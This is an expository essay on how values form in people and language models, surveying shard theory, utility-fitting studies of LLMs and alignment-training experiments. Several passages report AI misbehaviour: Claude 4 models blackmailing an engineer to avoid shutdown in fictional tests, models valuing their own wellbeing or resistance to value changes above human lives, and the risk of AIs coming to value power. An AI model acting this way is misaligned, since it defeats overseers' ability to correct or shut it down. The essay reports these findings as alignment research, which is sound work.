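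Pope and Turner begin their case for simple rewards with the limits on what genes can connect to reward. Genes can put a sugar sensor on the tongue and connect it to reward. But where a child's concept of death forms in the neocortex depends on what the child has learned, so genes have no obvious way to locate it. Critics reply that twin studies show that biases and abilities are partly heritable. Defenders answer that genes might only adjust how fast certain regions learn, which would affect someone's talent for mathematics without encoding any mathematical knowledge. Heritability can't settle the dispute because it shows that genes contribute to differences between people, not how they do so.

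A different criticism concerns values that change from the top down. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but neglects influences that may make value learning less local. Suppose Ana reads an argument about dairy farming and immediately stops ordering milk in every café, though she has never been rewarded for drinking black coffee in any of them. A defender could say that the argument activated an older shard, perhaps one for kindness to animals, but that shard would then have to govern her choices in situations very unlike those that formed it.

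Reward also does not fully explain what people endorse. Someone who takes pleasure in hurting others may wish she did not, and may never act on that pleasure. Shard theory can attribute her restraint to other shards. On another account, the pleasure is misleading evidence about what she values.

### Learning about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that the brain treats its own values as unknown facts and reward as evidence about them. In their example, someone who feels disgust at the thought of eating escamoles, the edible larvae of ants, might take the feeling as a sign that she really objects to eating them. But if she knows that she recoils from all insects, she learns much less from the disgust.

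Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that her values count against eating escamoles and, independently, a 30% chance that she has an automatic aversion to insects. Suppose also that either would cause disgust and nothing else would. Before she feels anything, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Once she feels disgust, the chance that her values count against eating escamoles rises to 0.30/0.51, or about 59%. If she then remembers how she reacts to beetles and becomes certain of the aversion, that chance falls back to 30%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The reluctant sadist can reason the same way and conclude that her pleasure comes from a quirk of her brain.

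According to shard theory, reward helps create values, whereas Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as evidence about values. If they are right, a value learner and the person it studies both have to infer that person's values from evidence, though the person has access to more of it.

One commenter objected that anyone who expects to love something and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about her values. If Ana expects escamoles to taste of butter and they taste of soap, decision theory already covers the case as a change in her beliefs, with her utilities unchanged. The commenter also thought that a person who outgrows a teenage ideal has changed, rather than discovered values she had all along.

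The objection works well for food but is less convincing when there is little left to learn about the thing being valued. Suppose Ana gets a promotion whose duties, pay and colleagues are exactly as she expected, and she feels nothing. She was wrong about something, but probably not about the job's features. The objector can still say that she was wrong about how the job would make her feel. But how it makes her feel is a fact about Ana as much as about the job, and it is close to what Wentworth and Lorell mean by evidence about values.

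They claim that the brain models the world as though the values existed, not that the values must exist. They imagine a reasoning machine built to believe that it lives in a simple simulated grid world but connected to a webcam. It would keep trying to learn about objects in the grid, although there are none. They also compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television. There is no real apple, yet a viewer can predict that a spot on the apple will still be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer blames the television, and someone whose rewards suddenly behave oddly may likewise suspect a fault in the signal.

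Another commenter replied that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the blue half is a fault or part of the picture. Suppose Ana loves singing but gets no pleasure from it while she is ill. She could say that the illness distorts the evidence, or that what she values is singing while healthy. An assistant booking her week has to choose between these descriptions, but her reward signals don't determine which is correct.

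The proposal predicts that if there is something stable to learn about, people's ideas of what they value should settle as evidence accumulates. Two people with the same pattern of rewards but different starting beliefs about themselves should also come to hold more similar ideas of what they value. One commenter accepted that desires shift as people learn and think, but saw no reason to expect them to converge on one set of values.

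### When separate values merge

Values may also change because people look for simpler principles behind them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Simplicity favours one principle over many, but this competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values and goals.

Utilitarians are Ngo's clearest example of people systematising their values. They start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, even where this conflicts with some of those intuitions. Many Westerners do this to a lesser extent by treating harm as central to morality, so they condemn harmless but shocking acts less than other people do. The urge to systematise is weaker outside morality, and people rarely try to do it with their taste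 in food.

Value learning is difficult partly because one set of values can merge into different general principles. Suppose Ana objects to litter, factory farming and a motorway through a wood. She might come to see all three as harm to nature or as causes of suffering. Both principles fit most of her past choices, but they conflict over whether to shoot deer to save a forest. Even a perfect record of her current values would not show which principle she will adopt.

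Ngo's main worry is that an AI trained to be curious, gain access to tools and stockpile resources might come to value power in general. Conversely, an AI that values acquiring resources but trains only where money is available may end up valuing money alone. Ngo's evidence consists of examples and analogies with the history of science, such as general relativity absorbing Newton's mechanics.

| Account | What stays fixed | What we should expect |
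|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | Fairly simple innate rewards and a rule for learning from them | Values that vary with a person's history of reward and with the situation |
| Byrnes | Richer innate drives, some of which change with age | Similar basic motives after very different upbringings |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Perhaps a stable pattern in a person's rewards | Beliefs about one's own values that settle with experience |
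| Ngo | No particular value, since simplicity and conservatism compete | Separate values that merge into broader ones, especially in morality |

These expectations can all be true at once. Similar drives might produce different shards in different people, who then simplify some of their values but not others.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Ngo's account suggests that more capable AI systems might have more coherent values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this trend in 23 language models (18 open-source and five proprietary). They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would look like indifference.

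They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it picks x about 92% of the time.

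Larger models fitted this pattern better and had fewer circular preferences. If each option in a pair were chosen with equal probability, 25% of triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

Several other results support the same conclusion. Large models gave a gamble a utility close to the average utility of its outcomes. They also valued intermediate situations according to the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

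Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. The results are good evidence of an orderly ranking that nobody wrote down in advance. But Afriat's theorem applies here as it did to Ana's coffees and buns, and a model that chooses consistently may be following some other rule, such as ranking outcomes by how good most writers in its training data would call them. Larger models' rankings were also more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data.

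They also found that simple readouts of a large model's internal activity could predict its utilities almost as well as its choices could. This shows that the information is present inside the model, though it may not affect the model's choices.

Their most striking results are exchange rates between goods, which they calculated by fitting U(N) = a·ln N + b for each good, where N is a quantity such as the number of lives saved. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Small errors in the fit can change these rates considerably. If a is 1 for both countries and the curves are 2.3 apart, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10 to 1, but if the true distance is 1.4, the rate is about 4 to 1.

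### Improving an option by degrees

Three papers from June 2026 tested how meaningful these rankings are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should usually also prefer an improved version of A to B. They expanded each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes into an ordered set of seven versions, with three weaker than the original and three stronger. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked their order. Each version was then compared with the same 30 other outcomes, with 20 trials per pair.

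Suppose the original outcome is that a town gets a library. The ladder might run from one shelf open on Fridays to a large building open every day. As the library improves, a model should choose it over a new sports hall at least as often as before. If the model picks the library 50% of the time at step four and 48% at step five, it fails the test for that comparison.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of comparisons passed. Yet when the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model might prefer the large library to the small one, the small one to the sports hall, and the sports hall to the large library.

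The table gives pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without extended reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 Nano is the smallest model in its family and GPT-5.4 is the largest.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
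| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale and that reasoning helps more. However, reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

The test also has a flaw that makes models hard to compare. A comparison passes as long as the choice rate never falls, so a model that rejected the library at every step would pass without being sensitive to its quality. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curves were notably flat. With reasoning, it showed a statistically clear trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. An untuned version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, but showed a clear trend in 87.4% of comparisons. The researchers scored that version by the exact probability it gave each answer, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

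The failures are still informative, because a model that prefers the better library in a direct comparison should choose it at least as often as the other library against the same rival. Failures were most common for outcomes about personal freedom and religion and least common for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, and argue that noise alone would spread the failures evenly across topics. But noise is most likely to change a choice when the options are almost equally preferred, and contested topics probably contain more of these choices.

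### Preferences that don't act as incentives

If a model wants some outcomes more than others, it might work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, which reproduces the basic result of Mazeika and colleagues.

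Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome named in the prompt. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three language models judged pairs of entries without knowing about the outcomes. The table compares this test with others that changed the prompt in different ways.

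| Entries the judges compared | How often the first one won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome at stake, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort, or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models produced better work when asked to try hard, and worse work when success would fund something harmful. But their own rankings made no reliable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

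This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general measure of motivation. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences, because a person's effort doesn't always follow her preferences either. A good translator may care more about one charity than another and still do equally careful work for both. Developers train assistants to help whoever asks, which would produce the same result. A model may also not believe that the sponsor exists, although the harmful outcomes still had an effect. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and co-workers, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but that the results for task performance were mixed or null.

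### Choices that depend on the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing when it made a choice. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total. Sometimes they got only the question, and at other times they had to choose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

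In one experiment, language models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. Changing the task led to significantly different choices in 37% of tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model used for comparison, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for only rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model picked its words.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes that were taken from Mazeika's study or were close variants of those in it. The overall order was similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The average change was a modest 2.5 places out of 50, though some changes mattered more. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing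 one death in the region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. That factor compares the highest of five rates with the lowest, so chance alone would produce some difference. They calculated each rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" set to zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked what quantities of two goods had equal utility. Ratios are unstable when the denominator is near zero. For example, if one outcome's utility moves from 0.1 to 0.2, every rate measured against it halves. The finding is good reason to distrust precise exchange rates, but it doesn't mean that the number of lives a model would trade changes by a factor of 2.47.

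The values inferred from a language model may also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values from short decisions about everyday dilemmas and from the order of arguments in long answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly in five families of small models. Training the models to follow human preferences modestly improved the match.

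As Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments don't show whether a model's values changed or only its interpretation of what the user wanted. A speechwriter might put different priorities into speeches for two politicians without changing her own. Someone who relies on a model's answers for a particular purpose needs to know about the shift in either case. But the shift refutes the idea of stable underlying values only if each answer reflects the model's own view.

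### Do the findings conflict?

One fixed utility function with noise could produce both the low rate of cycles in Mazeika's study and the frequent failures in Ajayi's. A softmax chooser with β = 1 will form a cycle among three options less than once in a thousand times if their utilities are 0, 4 and 8, but about 24% of the time if they are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are usually far apart in utility, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together.

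Small differences in wording probably decided the close choices. Random noise is a less likely explanation, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and the models usually chose one side nearly every time. If so, repeating the same question and averaging the answers would not remove the errors. The same is true of people who construct their answers.

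The papers disagree about interpretation more than about data. Zhou and Ackerman found orderly choices when they repeated the basic method, as did Trhlik and colleagues. The broad ranking that Mazeika and colleagues measured has held up. The later work undermines the inferences from that ranking to precise trade-offs, to a single ranking for every task, and to goals that the model will work for. The 60% figure from the museum question doesn't support the last inference, because naming a painting takes no effort.

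Ajayi's results conflict with Mazeika's claim about scale, though the problem with flat curves weakens this evidence. Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. A more capable model may respond more to context because it understands better what each task calls for. If so, it could be more sensitive to context and still have a more orderly ranking within each task.

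### Which training carries over

Developers need to know whether values a model learns in one setting will guide it in another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional tests in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved this way. Their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but the tests gave them tools and let them act on their own.

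The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of similar cases in which the AI resisted temptation, but this reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then prompted the model that wrote the examples to reason about its ethics and values, and removed that prompt before training. The new examples ended in the same kind of refusal but explained it better, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

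In a very different set of examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test. The rate rose to 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

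In another experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Examples that include reasons seem to carry over better to new situations, much as an observer learns more from knowing why Ana goes to café A than from knowing how often she goes. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot fully explain why the methods work and that they tested a limited set of scenarios.

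The models' behavior in the experiments also depended on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The team suspects that a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

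A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement without a measured rate, but it draws on newer models and investigations of real incidents. It is compatible with the earlier experiments, which compared many training sets and found that most of the obvious ones did badly. The best methods from those experiments may not generalize to every situation that a model now encounters.

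Lindsey's team wants to look inside models partly because the models' written reasoning may become a poorer guide to their behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. If a model behaves well in a test, internal evidence might show whether it did so for the reasons its developers taught it or because it recognised the kind of situation.

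Shard theory predicts that training creates motives that particular situations activate, which fits the narrow results well. The advice experiment is harder to count for or against the theory. A defender can say that the training strengthened ethical reasoning, which many situations activate, but this is a prediction only if someone says in advance which situations share the relevant computation. Most of the training in these experiments had models imitate text, so it didn't test the theory's claim about reward.

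### From models to people

Language models learn from what people wrote, so a model that ranks outcomes as people do is not independent evidence of how people work. Models also don't experience hunger or go through puberty, so if one behaves well after training on stories about good behaviour, that is little evidence of what innate drives contribute to a child's values.

Language models show that a system can give orderly answers to thousands of forced choices even though nobody wrote a ranking into it, and that those answers can fail to predict how hard the system works. A psychologist who finds an orderly ranking in people's answers therefore has to test separately whether it motivates them, as Zhou and Ackerman did with models.

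Language models also illustrate Millidge's point that a predictive system can have many different goals. They are first trained to reduce errors in predicting text, but what they learn to favour depends on the text and on later training. This does not rule out Worley's revised theory, in which set points supply the goals.

The most useful experiments would involve copying one model, giving the copies the same rewards in different orders, and seeing whether they end up with the same values, which no one can do with a child. Shard theory predicts lasting differences, because early motives affect what a learner seeks out and so what gets strengthened next. If the copies converged regardless of the order, that would be evidence against the importance of early history in networks of that kind. Researchers would still need separate evidence that human brains learn in a similar way before drawing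 the same conclusion about Ana.
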